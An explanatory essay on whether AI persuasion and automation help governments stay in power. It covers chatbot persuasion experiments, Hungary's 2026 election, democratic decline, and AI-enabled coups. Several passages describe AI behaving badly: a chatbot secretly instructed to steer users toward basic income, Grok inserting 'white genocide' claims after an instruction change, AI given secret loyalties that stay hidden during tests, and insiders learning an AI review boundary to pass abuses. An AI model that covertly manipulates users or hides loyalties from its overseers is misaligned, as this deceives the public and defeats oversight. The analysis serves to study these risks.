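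The chatbot making covert arguments brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The arguments had little effect on people who did see them, an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

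The comparison between 1 point and 21 somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many of the covert arguments had had days or weeks to fade. Participants whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours showed an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, which is three times the average for the covert group but less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

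Some rough arithmetic shows what this means for a campaign. Suppose a party persuades 5% of voters to have a full conversation with its chatbot, one in ten of them changes their vote as a result, and half of those keep to the change until election day. The party gains

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.0025,

or a quarter of a percentage point. Even 5% may be optimistic. In late September 2026, weeks before the US midterm elections, only about 0.5% of American conversations with the chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures from its developer, Anthropic, that Velez and colleagues cite. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. People who do raise politics tend to be the most interested in it, and their views are usually the hardest to change. Voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side, which participants in these experiments did not.

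A determined company might be able to sway voters more than the covert experiment did. The researchers told the chatbot to be discreet and changed only its instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive. People may also discuss politics with chatbots more often in future. A shift of a quarter of a point can decide a close election, though most of the governments that lost in 2024 would still have lost.

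### When both sides have the same tools

If AI persuades equally well for everyone, government and opposition efforts should largely cancel out. Experiments give this symmetry argument some support. In Lin and colleagues' study, chatbots won people over to candidates on both sides, though not always to the same degree. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

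Equal tools do not guarantee equal reach, however. Let a be the share of voters whom the incumbent can get into a persuasive conversation, b the share whom the challenger can get into one, and e the chance that such a conversation changes a vote. The incumbent's net gain is

e × (a − b).

If the incumbent and the challenger are equally persuasive and reach the same share of voters, the incumbent gains nothing, however persuasive AI becomes. If the incumbent reaches 10% of voters, the challenger reaches 6%, and each wins over 5% of the voters they reach, the incumbent gains 0.2 percentage points. Doubling that 5% to 10% doubles the gain to 0.4 points. More persuasive AI therefore increases the advantage of reaching more voters, and holding office can widen an incumbent's reach in several ways.

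Governments hold contact details that parties lack. The election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR) reports in its *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) that Hungary's government used personal data from people who had signed up for state programmes to send them messages that largely matched the ruling party's. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, adds that the data reportedly came partly from databases created for public health announcements. Since tailoring arguments to the individual adds little persuasive power, such data may be useful mainly because it lets a government contact millions of people directly.

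A governing party can use public money to send messages it would otherwise have to fund itself. The Hungarian government ran a "national petition" on Ukraine, and Prime Minister Viktor Orbán wrote to voters about the war on official letterhead. State-owned companies advertised on the same themes. A 2018 amendment had exempted state communication from campaign rules, so such spending faced few limits.

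A government might also influence what chatbots tell everyone. So far, the best-documented cases of political steering involve owners rather than governments. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. Users noticed almost at once, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Musk was then advising President Trump, who had made similar claims, but there is no evidence that the government asked for the change.

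Governments also have more direct means of control. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese companies' models avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. In July 2025 Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The order does not cover what companies offer the public, but a firm that wants government contracts may prefer to build one model that meets the standard and offer it to both the government and the public. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI suppliers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even when all campaigns have equal access to AI.

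Two things may limit such influence. In the covert experiment, participants whose chatbot secretly argued with them rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers. Outsiders can also discover a slant by testing the chatbot, as the Dutch data protection authority did. These limits depend on people having other chatbots to use and on auditors being free to publish their findings.

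The first limit is weaker for a government's own chatbot, since someone who needs a permit cannot get it from another provider. Albania has gone furthest in giving such a system a political role. Diella launched in January 2025 as an assistant on the state's website for public services. In September, after winning a fourth term, Prime Minister Edi Rama named it minister for public procurement, and the government showed parliament a video in which Diella's avatar defended the appointment. The opposition protested. The appointment came too late to have helped Rama win the election. If people rarely discuss politics with a general chatbot, they probably do so even less with one they are using to request a birth certificate. An official assistant could still win the government some goodwill by working well and crediting the government for the service.

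### Hungary under Fidesz

Hungary's election of April 2026 is the closest thing yet to a real test of whether AI persuasion favours those in office, because the governing party, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz, had the data, the money and much of the media, and used AI far more than its opponents did. Fidesz won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution on its own. It wrote a new constitution and a new electoral law, and appointed the leaders of the Constitutional Court, the prosecution service, the media regulator and other bodies. It won two-thirds of the seats again in 2014, 2018 and 2022. In 2022 it took 135 of 199 seats with 54% of the vote.

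Hispán describes the result as an "electoral autocracy", in which voters can still change the government but the ruling party has built lasting advantages into the system. Political scientists also use "competitive authoritarianism" for a regime that holds real elections on terms so unfair that the incumbent seldom loses.

The media were among the most important of these advantages. Government advertising went mostly to friendly outlets, and in 2018 pro-government owners gave more than 400 outlets to a single foundation. During the 2026 campaign, the main public news channel, M1, devoted about 43% of its news airtime to the government and 22% to Fidesz, mostly in a neutral or positive tone. The main opposition party, Tisza, received 29%, mostly negative. But Fidesz never had a monopoly, unlike the German government that controlled radio in 1933. Independent news sites had large audiences,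 and the commercial channel RTL was fairly balanced.

Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, had belonged to the governing elite and was once married to Orbán's justice minister. He broke with the government in early 2024, after the president pardoned a man who had helped cover up sexual abuse in a children's home. That June, Tisza won about 30% of the vote in the European Parliament election.

### The AI campaign

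Fidesz built its 2026 campaign on the claim that Tisza would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine, and used AI to illustrate it. In February it published a realistic video of a girl waiting for her father, who is then captured and executed. Reuters confirmed that the video was made with Google's AI models. The video drew more than 1.5 million views on two Fidesz pages, according to *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail*, a study by the Budapest research institute Political Capital. Orbán's official Facebook page carried another video, in which an AI-generated Magyar takes a late-night call from the president of the European Commission.

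Both videos carried an AI label, but some other Fidesz videos did not. Pro-government media also circulated a fake, AI-written Tisza programme that included a tax on pets. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, reports that every household received a tabloid about these supposed promises despite a court ruling against the claims.

Tisza, the challenger in Hungary's 2026 election, used little AI content, according to *Breaking the Spell* (Kapronczay, Schultz and Varga, 2026), an analysis published by the democracy network D-Hub. The opposite was true in the United States, where challengers had more AI content than incumbents. In January, Szelényi (2026) had predicted in *New Tricks and AI Tools in Hungary's High-Stakes Election* that the governing party, Fidesz, would use "unprecedented methods of electoral manipulation" to stay in power, and was largely right about the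 methods.

### The result

Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats on 12 April 2026, according to the election office's final count, reported in Reuters' *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026). Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally fell to 52 seats, and the far-right Mi Hazánk took the other six. Turnout was close to 80%, and Orbán conceded the same night.

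Reports give different figures for Tisza's share of the vote because Hungarians vote for both a local candidate and a party list. Tisza's candidates won 55.3% of the constituency vote. Its list won 53.2%, according to the election office figure in Xinhua's *NEO confirms Tisza's landslide victory in Hungarian elections* (2026). Without the votes from abroad, the list's share was 55.8%. Fidesz's list won 38.6%.

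The electoral system that Fidesz designed made its defeat worse. Tisza won 71% of the seats with 53.2% of the vote, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026). The rules favour the largest party, which for 16 years had been Fidesz. In Malaysia, by contrast, rural strongholds kept the ruling coalition in office after it had lost the popular vote. An advantage that goes to the largest party is less secure for an incumbent than one tied to its own voters.

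Tisza's rise also counts against the idea of a frozen party hierarchy. The party had no seats in the outgoing parliament and won a two-thirds majority about two years after its leader entered opposition politics. But its rise fits Vacarelu's view that newcomers can succeed only if a large party makes serious mistakes.

### Why Tisza won

Before the 2026 election, Hungary had been through high inflation and years of stagnation, and public services had deteriorated. In Lakmusz's *Experts' takeaways from the Hungarian election* (2026), the media researcher Ágnes Urbán recalls that the fund manager Viktor Zsiday had predicted the result fairly well from economic data. She concludes that she and other observers may have overestimated the effect of the propaganda. Political Capital replies that hardship alone does not remove a government that can blame it on others, as Fidesz had done successfully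 in earlier elections. In 2026 voters also had a rival they could imagine in office. By June 2025, 53% of people polled thought Magyar competent to be prime minister, compared with 44% for Orbán.

Tisza reached voters in person. Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages, sometimes holding over five events in a day, and more than 2,500 local groups supported the campaign. Visegrad Insight's *Political Economy of Péter Magyar's Victory* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 50,000 volunteers. Such a network can reach voters despite hostile television coverage, and AI cannot easily replace it. The volunteers may have been as much a result of Tisza's popularity as a cause of it.

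Magyar also warned supporters about smears before they appeared, sometimes using leaks from inside the government's communications network. Psychologists call this prebunking, and experiments have found that people resist a misleading message better if they have already seen a weak version of it or learned how it works. Journalists and experts gave similar warnings about Russian interference. Political Capital thinks the warnings may have discouraged parts of the pro-government media from fully using an alleged sex video involving two Tisza figures. Nobody has measured how many votes the warnings saved.

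The government's own media may have misled its leaders. *Orbán's Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story* (Demeny and Krekó, 2026) argues that much of the governing camp came to believe that Orbán could not lose and that the opposition was weak. Friendly pollsters supplied reassuring numbers. The campaign kept warning of war while the share of Hungarians who saw it as an immediate threat fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. This explanation is plausible, but Demeny and Krekó infer what Fidesz's leaders believed from how they campaigned. The leaders may have known that they were behind and had no better message.

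A decision made outside Hungary also hurt Fidesz. By October 2025 Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, had stopped selling political advertising in the European Union because of new transparency rules. In the first nine months of that year, Fidesz, government agencies and their allies had spent €9.2 million on the two companies' platforms, 87% of all political advertising spending there. Tech Policy Press' *Orbán's Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation Is Not a Political Magic Trick* concludes that the ban made it easier for more nuanced messages to reach voters, though some observers had expected the reverse. Fidesz got some advertisements past the filters and posted two to three times as much as Tisza on some platforms, but Magyar's posts drew far more reactions. The ban shows how much it can matter who controls the platforms, which in this case was not the incumbent.

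### What the AI videos did

In a telephone survey of 1,000 adults two weeks before the vote, 73% said they had come across manipulative AI content on social media. Of these, 37% had at some point believed a fake was real. But 90% of all respondents called the use of such content in politics entirely unacceptable, and Krekó and colleagues see this as one reason the content had limited success.

The videos may have worked even on people who disapproved of them, since people often say they dislike negative advertising that still affects them. A poll that Reuters reported in February found that 23% of voters, and 57% of Fidesz supporters, thought a Tisza government would take Hungary into the war. The videos may have helped keep those supporters loyal, though the same message was also on television, billboards and posters. Many of the published explanations come from one institute, Political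 Capital, whose director, Péter Krekó, helped write or contributed to several of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

It is impossible to tell from the result whether the videos gained votes, lost them or made no difference, because there was no comparable election without AI. Fidesz lost the list vote by almost 15 points. If AI had moved three points from Tisza to Fidesz, the gap without it would have been nearly 21 points, and Orbán would have lost either way. In a close election, a shift of that size could have kept him in office.

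The campaign also tested only one kind of AI persuasion. Fidesz mostly used AI to make videos, which people scroll past in seconds, rather than to hold the long conversations that worked best in the experiments. A government that combined its databases with chatbots able to hold such conversations might do better, if voters were willing to talk to them.

The Hungarian election shows that an incumbent with friendly media, public money, state data and AI can lose, but only in a country where the opposition can organise and the authorities count the votes properly. ODIHR and its partners found serious bias in the campaign but judged the voting positively in 99% of the polling stations they visited. Fidesz had weakened many checks on its power without taking away the voters' ability to remove it. Tisza now has a two-thirds majority, as Fidesz did in 2010, and within its first hundred days in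 office it had begun to reshape the Constitutional Court and the judiciary.

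## How a secure leader could become an authoritarian one

Hungarian voters removed a government that had spent 16 years weakening the checks on its power. The third step in the argument about AI is that leaders who no longer risk being voted out will remove whatever checks remain. Democracies can become authoritarian in several ways, and AI would play a different part in each.

### Four kinds of change in one invented country

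*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) gives the common definition of authoritarianism as a political system with little pluralism, little competition or an executive that answers to nobody. Such governments often manipulate information because it takes fewer resources than open violence, and they use threats to deter wider opposition.

Tarvia, a hypothetical country, has an elected parliament, independent courts and a lively press. Its president, Renn, has just won a fair election. Renn's party passes a law that forces older judges to retire, and Renn gives their posts to allies. Another law puts a loyal official in charge of broadcasting licences. Each step is legal, and no single step ends democracy. This is executive aggrandisement, the step-by-step removal of checks on an elected leader, mostly by legal means.

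Six years later, Tarvia still holds elections, and officials count the votes correctly. But television stations ignore the opposition and tax inspectors keep visiting its donors, so the opposition seldom wins. Tarvia now has competitive authoritarianism, as many political scientists thought Hungary did under Fidesz.

Alternatively, troops could occupy Tarvia's parliament one night and install a general. That would be a coup, an illegal seizure of power that usually takes hours or days. If Renn sent the troops to close parliament and then ruled alone, it would be a self-coup. President Kais Saied carried one out in Tunisia in 2021.

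Power is concentrated when one person or a small group can make decisions and no one else can stop or remove them. Renn could concentrate power through executive aggrandisement or a coup. Power could also become concentrated outside the government. If three companies ran the software that Tarvia's ministries, banks and newspapers relied on, their owners might be able to overrule any president, even if elections stayed fair.

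Persuasive chatbots could help Renn win the majority needed to change the laws, but they would do little for the general, who needs armed force.

### How democracies are declining now

The most detailed figures come from the V-Dem Institute, which asks thousands of experts to rate countries on hundreds of aspects of democracy. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Democracy was declining in 44 countries, home to 41% of the world's people, and improving in 18, home to 5%. The number of declining countries has fallen from a record 50 in 2021. But a country also leaves the list when its decline ends in a stable autocracy, as happened in Russia and Turkey.

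Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those no longer are. This 54% is only a rough guide to the danger. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list within the past two years and may still break down. But the list also leaves out countries that have stopped their decline, such as Brazil, Poland and South Korea. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, which found that only about a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once a decline had begun.

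Executive aggrandisement has been the typical form of democratic decline for the past 25 years, according to Nord and colleagues, but there are exceptions. Soldiers took power in Burkina Faso in 2022 and in Niger in 2023. In Peru, which has had seven presidents since its decline began in 2021, the legislature may be the main cause. Governments censor the media in 32 of the 44 declining countries and repress civil society groups in 30. Worldwide, freedom of expression was getting worse in 44 countries and the quality of elections in 22, so press freedom often declines before the quality of elections does.

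The United States fits this pattern. Its overall score for liberal democracy fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hungary took more than four years to fall as far under Viktor Orbán. The score for Congress's ability to restrain the president dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025 alone, while the score for the courts slipped from 0.90 to 0.84. The score for elections hardly moved, but the experts rate elections only in years when they are held, so the 2025 figure reflects the 2024 vote.

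The size of the global decline in democracy depends on how it is measured. The average country's democracy score is 10% below its 2012 peak and back at its 1995 level. Weighted by population, the score has fallen 30%, to its 1978 level. Our World in Data (2022), in an article updated in April 2026, compared the leading measures of democracy and called the decline substantial but also "uncertain and limited". According to Re: Russia, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, thinks the current wave of decline is moving much more slowly than those of the twentieth century and usually ends in less complete control. The number of declining countries has been rising since around the turn of the century, long before large language models existed, so the trend cannot be evidence of their effect.

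### Safety from defeat or fear of it

Leaders often start removing checks before they are safe from defeat. *The US 2020 Election and Learning from History* (Przeworski, 2021) describes a gradual decay in which the opposition becomes unable to win, or to take office if it does win, while institutions lose their ability to control the executive. Fidesz had lost two of the previous three elections when it won in Hungary in 2010, and it began rewriting the country's rules straight away.

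Leaders' fear of losing, which makes a country's first handover of power through elections rare, may also lead them to remove checks on their power. Przeworski draws on a model he built with Gonzalo Rivero and Tianyang Xi, in which parties respect election results only if the stakes are neither too small nor too large. The stakes are how much better winning is than losing. If they are tiny, the loser can claim victory without much resistance, because the winner has little reason to fight for office. If they are greater than the harm from a violent conflict, the loser prefers to fight.

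Similar reasoning applies to a leader deciding whether to take over a court that protects fair elections. Suppose that q is the chance of losing the next election if the court stays independent, L is what the leader would lose by defeat, and C is the cost of taking over the court. If control of the court would guarantee re-election, fear of defeat is reason enough to act when

q × L > C.

Suppose C is 20. If a defeated leader would retire on a pension, L might be 10, so q × L could never exceed C and the leader would not take over the court. If a defeated leader would go to prison, L might be 100. With an even chance of defeat, q × L would be 50, and the leader would take over the court. If AI cut the chance of defeat to 10%, q × L would fall to 10, and the leader would leave the court alone. In this case, reducing the chance of defeat would protect the court, contrary to the third link.

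But safety can also lower C, because C includes the votes a leader loses by attacking a court. If C fell from 20 to 5, the frightened leader would act even with a 10% chance of defeat. A leader who wants to steal public money or push through a disputed policy also gains from a weak court, even without fear of losing an election.

Both insecure and secure leaders have threatened democracy. Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea was politically weak when he declared martial law in December 2024, as the opposition controlled parliament. A Brazilian court convicted Jair Bolsonaro of trying to stay in power through a coup after he lost the 2022 election. Nayib Bukele of El Salvador was very popular when his party's legislators replaced the country's top judges in 2021, and they abolished presidential term limits in 2025. Sweden's Social Democrats, however, were secure in power for decades and left the courts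 alone.

Opportunity may explain why leaders turn authoritarian better than either safety or fear does. Orbán and Bukele moved against the courts soon after winning legislative majorities large enough to do so, while Yoon and Bolsonaro lacked such majorities and their power grabs failed. If opportunity does matter more, AI that turned ordinary victories into two-thirds majorities would be more dangerous than AI that made narrow victories more certain. AI could also raise L, because a party that expects its rival to govern with far better surveillance has more to fear from losing.

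### What a history of alternation protects against

Przeworski's figures for 1820 to 2008 show how far the risk of a constitutional breakdown falls as a run of regular elections accumulates alternations.

| Alternations so far | Runs that got this far | Runs that then broke down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 423 | 214 |
| 1 | 156 | 26 |
| 2 | 102 | 13 |
| 3 | 72 | 5 |
| 4 | 42 | 4 |
| 5 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 23 | 1 |
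| More than 6 | 18 | 0 |

Half of the runs broke down before a first alternation. After five or six alternations, about 4% did, and none of the 18 that went further had broken down by 2008. With so few runs, even a 10% risk of breakdown in each would have left a 15% chance of seeing no breakdowns (0.9^18).

Wealth offers democracies similar protection. By Przeworski's count, the only democracy to collapse at a higher income per head than Argentina had in 1976 was Thailand in 2014, which was only slightly richer.

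By these standards, the United States in 2020 was about as safe as a country can be. It was rich, and since 1800 the party in the White House had lost and peacefully handed over power 22 times. A statistical model based on income and past handovers put the risk of a constitutional breakdown at around one in a billion. Yet Donald Trump refused to concede, a crowd broke into the Capitol on the day Congress was due to confirm the result, and Joe Biden took office in a city full of troops. Democracy survived, which is consistent with the estimate. But Przeworski, who knew of no similar event in any democracy as rich and as practised at handing over power, calls the election an anomaly.

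He suspects that the model left out political hostility, which raises the stakes of losing. By 2016, 41% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans saw the other party as a threat to the nation. He also notes that the historical data record breakdowns that happened on a specific date, such as 11 September 1973 in Chile. Executive aggrandisement has no such date, so a country can keep its good record while its institutions weaken. The steep fall in the American scores in 2025 supports this warning. A long history of alternation makes a coup or a cancelled election unlikely, but it gives less assurance against a slow decline, and none of the elections in the table took place in a world with capable AI.

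### The argument from dependence

A different argument starts from what rulers need, whether or not they are safe at the polls. It has four steps:

1. Rulers need soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers.
2. That need restrains them, because people can refuse to cooperate.
3. AI could replace many of these people.
4. The restraint would then weaken.

von Knebel reviews historical research that supports the first two steps. European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars, when governments needed mass armies and higher taxes. Industrial employers came to need educated workers, which made public schooling attractive to the powerful as well. On this view, rulers shared power largely because they needed something in return.

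*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) adds the example of rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and so depend less on taxing their people. Many are autocracies, which can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. But Norway and Botswana have stayed democratic with large revenues from oil and diamonds respectively. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and Botswana held its first democratic elections before its diamond mines opened. A government's dependence on its citizens may therefore matter more for gaining democracy than for keeping it. If so, AI would threaten established democracies less than the historical argument suggests.

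The restraint is easiest to see when a leader gives an illegal order. When Yoon sent troops to South Korea's parliament, many soldiers moved slowly and avoided confrontation. Members of parliament got inside and voted down his martial law decree within hours.

An illegal plan is also more likely to be exposed when it needs more people. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 82% with 20 participants and less than 1% with 500 (0.99^500). Real people do not decide independently, however, and fear can keep thousands quiet at once. Stalin's need for millions of workers and soldiers did not stop him from killing a great many of them.

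#### How many supporters a ruler needs

One explanation of why such a ruler can survive is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a formal role in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy, the coalition is a large share of the voters, while in a dictatorship it may be a few dozen officers and party officials.

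In a simplified version, a leader has a fixed yearly budget and needs W supporters from a selectorate of S people. A challenger can offer those supporters the whole budget for one year. After that, the challenger picks a new coalition at random, so a supporter who changed sides has only a W/S chance of being in it. If people value next year's income at a fraction d of this year's, the share of the budget that the leader must spend to keep supporters loyal is

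(1 − d) / (1 − d × W/S).

When d is 0.9, a leader who needs the support of half the selectorate must spend 18% of the budget on supporters. A leader who needs only a thousandth of it must spend just 10%, and each supporter still receives far more. People in a small coalition stay loyal because they are well paid and easy to replace.

AI that did the work of soldiers and officials would reduce W. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders rely on a much smaller coalition. But under the formula, even a small coalition is expensive to keep loyal if few other people could take its members' places. Suppose a ruler depends on 100 engineers to keep the AI systems running, and only 120 people in the country can do the job. Then W/S is 0.83, and loyalty costs 40% of the budget. Such a group may restrain a ruler more than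 a million easily replaced people would, at least until AI can also do the engineers' work.

#### Slow adoption and the people still needed

The least certain step is whether AI can replace enough people. von Knebel considers it unlikely that drones will entirely replace human defence staff in the near term, and notes that AI development still depends on scarce human talent. Armies and ministries also change slowly, and machines need people to supply and repair them. Rose Hadshar, who studies the effects of advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving then.

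Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed up the adoption of AI. A state that keeps people in jobs that machines do better may fall behind its rivals, and governments that value control will like AI officials that take no bribes and build no power base of their own. Even if AI had not replaced everyone, a ruler who no longer needed the people most likely to refuse orders would already have escaped much of the restraint.

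The effect on workers' power would be more gradual. Labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. If output falls in proportion to the strikers' share of income, a strike by a quarter of all workers puts 15% of the economy at risk (0.25 × 0.60). If AI reduced labour's share to 10%, the same strike would threaten only 2.5%. Tax revenue would also come increasingly from AI profits. Redistributing those profits would keep people out of poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

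#### Rivals, courts and regional governments

The last step of the argument, that replacing soldiers and workers with AI would weaken the restraints on a leader, leaves out the checks that do not depend on them. Owners of AI companies would gain influence over a government that relied on their taxes, although they might use it only for their own benefit. Opposition parties, regional governments and citizens would also have AI. Hadshar accepts that it might help the majority organise faster and push for its interests more effectively than before. The outcome would then depend on how far the government's AI systems were ahead of everyone else's.

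Courts and federal structures divide legal authority, and better software does not change who holds it. Przeworski notes that the United States is the only country where the rules for national elections differ from one region to another. He sees this as part of an unusually unclear system, but it also prevents a president from taking over the elections by replacing the staff of one national office. American courts held up better than Congress in V-Dem's scores for 2025, but their power has limits. When the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs, he imposed a new 10% tariff under a different law.

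A court also needs officials who will carry out its rulings even if the leader objects. If AI systems did that work, the court's power would depend on whether their designers had made them obey the law or the leader.

### AI that obeys one person

The danger of AI systems that put one person above the law is the main subject of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They discuss AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, and describe three ways in which it could make a seizure of power easier:

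- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. A head of state might press for military systems to put his or her commands first, whatever the law said.
- Developers could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden during tests.
- A few officials or company executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

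Davidson and colleagues think that, even without robot soldiers, loyal AI in government offices could expand surveillance, censorship and propaganda until the leader could carry out a self-coup. Strikes and civil disobedience might then fail, because AI could do the strikers' work.

This route does not depend on the first two links of the argument about AI, because the leader does not have to be popular or safe from defeat. In the earlier formula, a president who expects to lose and go to prison has a high q × L, and obedient machines lower C. Frequent turnover would not protect against this and might even provide the motive.

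Papers disagree about whether authoritarian regimes could rely on AI to be loyal. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because strong states rely on loyalty, honour and sacrifice, which a machine can only simulate. It adds that AI systems can move across borders and that a state has no obvious way to punish them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues instead that regimes would find it much easier to make AI supporters permanently loyal than human ones.

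A ruler may not need sincere devotion, since soldiers who obey out of fear or for pay have kept many dictators in power. But the ruler does need AI systems that follow orders reliably, even in untested situations, and that no engineer or foreign intelligence service has tampered with. A system with a secret loyalty threatens the ruler too, because it might be loyal to someone else. This objection weakens as developers get better at making AI do what its operators want. That progress could make a seizure of power more feasible, unless the systems also refuse illegal orders.

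### Concentration of power without a coup

Hadshar told Qureshi that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup or an obvious end to democracy. Today, anyone who wants to run a giant company or invade a country needs the cooperation of many people, which limits what they can do. With enough computing power, a small group could create millions of AI workers instead. Money would buy labour much more easily, so wealth and power would reinforce each other more quickly.

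Hadshar does not expect countries like the United States to take away the vote. In the scenario she describes, small groups within the parties still choose the candidates, but they increasingly use biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so they nominate people who approve of those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, and the candidate who promises the most generous payments from the state wins. Voters get richer and are content, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

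In such a country the governing party could change at every election. This is almost the opposite of what Vacarelu fears, since turnover would continue but lose its meaning. Turnover statistics would not show this change, so a better test would be whether a new government could reverse an important decision that the companies wanted to keep.

The hardest thing to explain is why voters and rival elites would accept it. Qureshi asked why people would give up political power that earlier generations had fought to win. Hadshar answers that they would keep the vote and might not notice how little it decided. She admits that almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including some of today's powerful people, but thinks they might fail to act together in time. She agrees that deliberate attempts to take power are more worrying than drift. Her scenario requires the parties,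 the press and the public all to fail, even though any candidate could win votes by running against the oligarchs.

Matthew Botvinick, a researcher at Yale and the AI company Anthropic, warns in *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* (2026) that anger at AI could bring to power the people who would use AI to dominate everyone else. Writing in a personal capacity for the French magazine Le Grand Continent, he says that hostility to a government captured by corrupt oligarchs dominated the campaign for the 2026 US midterm elections. In September, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both took up this theme, speaking one after the other at the same meeting in Washington. Botvinick supports federal laws on AI safety, but thinks that much of the public debate has settled for attacking symbols such as data centres and the heads of AI companies.

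In the essay, the danger comes from a challenger who wins because voters are angry about AI, so an incumbent must first lose. This reverses the usual order of the argument. In a partial precedent, European governing parties lost votes to populists as mobile internet spread. But for Botvinick's warning to come true, the winner would also have to embrace a technology that his or her supporters hate, and then overcome the courts and other checks. Many populists have lost office without becoming dictators. Botvinick works for one of the companies that voters are angry at, so readers have reason to be cautious about his account of the critics, though this does not make the risk less real.

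## What happens when a new government inherits automated administration

A leader with authoritarian aims may inherit automated procedures from a well-meaning government. Peterson, of the University of Poitiers, has formally modelled how such a leader could pursue executive aggrandisement through official decisions that look lawful.

Suppose a leader wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents without openly breaking the law. If people run the agency, the leader has to persuade many of them to read the rules selectively and give matching reasons. If the agency uses a language model to review its cases, far fewer people have to agree, and the model can process many cases and write a plausible reason for each.

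### How the model works

The model has three stages:

1. Lawmakers set safeguards, such as access controls and appeal procedures, which change slowly.
2. Agencies adopt AI under pressure to cut costs and delays.
3. A new government takes over. It is autocratic with probability δ and democratic with probability 1 − δ.

Some government actions are clearly lawful and others clearly unlawful, but many are contested because constitutions and statutes cannot settle every case in advance. An agency needs a procedure that gives each proposed action either a pass, which lets it go ahead, or a flag, which delays, changes or blocks it. A pass is an administrative judgment that a court may later disagree with. Peterson calls the boundary between passed and flagged actions the "alignment surface". Here, "alignment" means that decisions match law and procedure, not that an AI system shares human values.

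Using language models leads agencies to draw this boundary more firmly. A model may treat similar cases differently, and officials cannot easily defend that in court, so agencies add cut-off scores, standard reasons and detailed records. These help outsiders check decisions, but they also make the boundary stable enough for insiders to learn where it lies.

Two quantities describe the system. Scale, x, is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review. Codification, s, measures how standardised and repeatable the review is, from 0 to 1. Greater scale usually requires more codification, because staff can check only a limited number of doubtful cases by hand. If they can handle 12% of all cases and AI reviews 60%, they can check at most one in five of the cases AI reviews.

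An autocrat can then damage democracy in two ways. One is to break the law openly, which succeeds with probability F₀. The other is to revise contested actions until they pass review and let them gradually weaken the checks on the government. Suppose each attempt has a small chance a of producing a harmful action that passes and stays in force long enough to matter. With M attempts at each of N decision points, the chance of at least one success is

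1 − (1 − a)^(M × N).

If a is one in a thousand, 500 attempts give a 39% chance. Peterson replaces this with a simpler formula for the chance p that contested actions succeed:

p = 1 − e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs.

Here μ₀ is the vulnerability that would exist without standardised AI review, and η measures how much an insider can gain from the system's feedback. Good safeguards lower both. The total chance that democracy fails under an autocrat is

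F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ).

By failure Peterson means that courts and other bodies can no longer reliably stop or reverse what the government does, even if elections continue.

### When more rules make matters worse

The first result is a threshold. If p̄ is the highest chance of successful abuse that a country will tolerate, the system becomes exploitable when

μ₀ + ηxs > −ln(1 − p̄).

A country moves towards the threshold by sending more decisions through AI review, standardising that review, or letting its safeguards weaken. Because p̄ is a level of concern that somebody has chosen, nothing abrupt happens when the country crosses the threshold.

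The second result concerns codification. Clear rules and records make open lawbreaking easier to detect, so they lower F₀. But the first rules prevent most of the blatant abuse, and later ones add less. More codification raises the total risk once

(1 − F₀)ηx > D,

where D is how fast F₀ is still falling as codification rises. In words, the harm from making the boundary easier to learn then exceeds what is left to gain from deterring open abuse.

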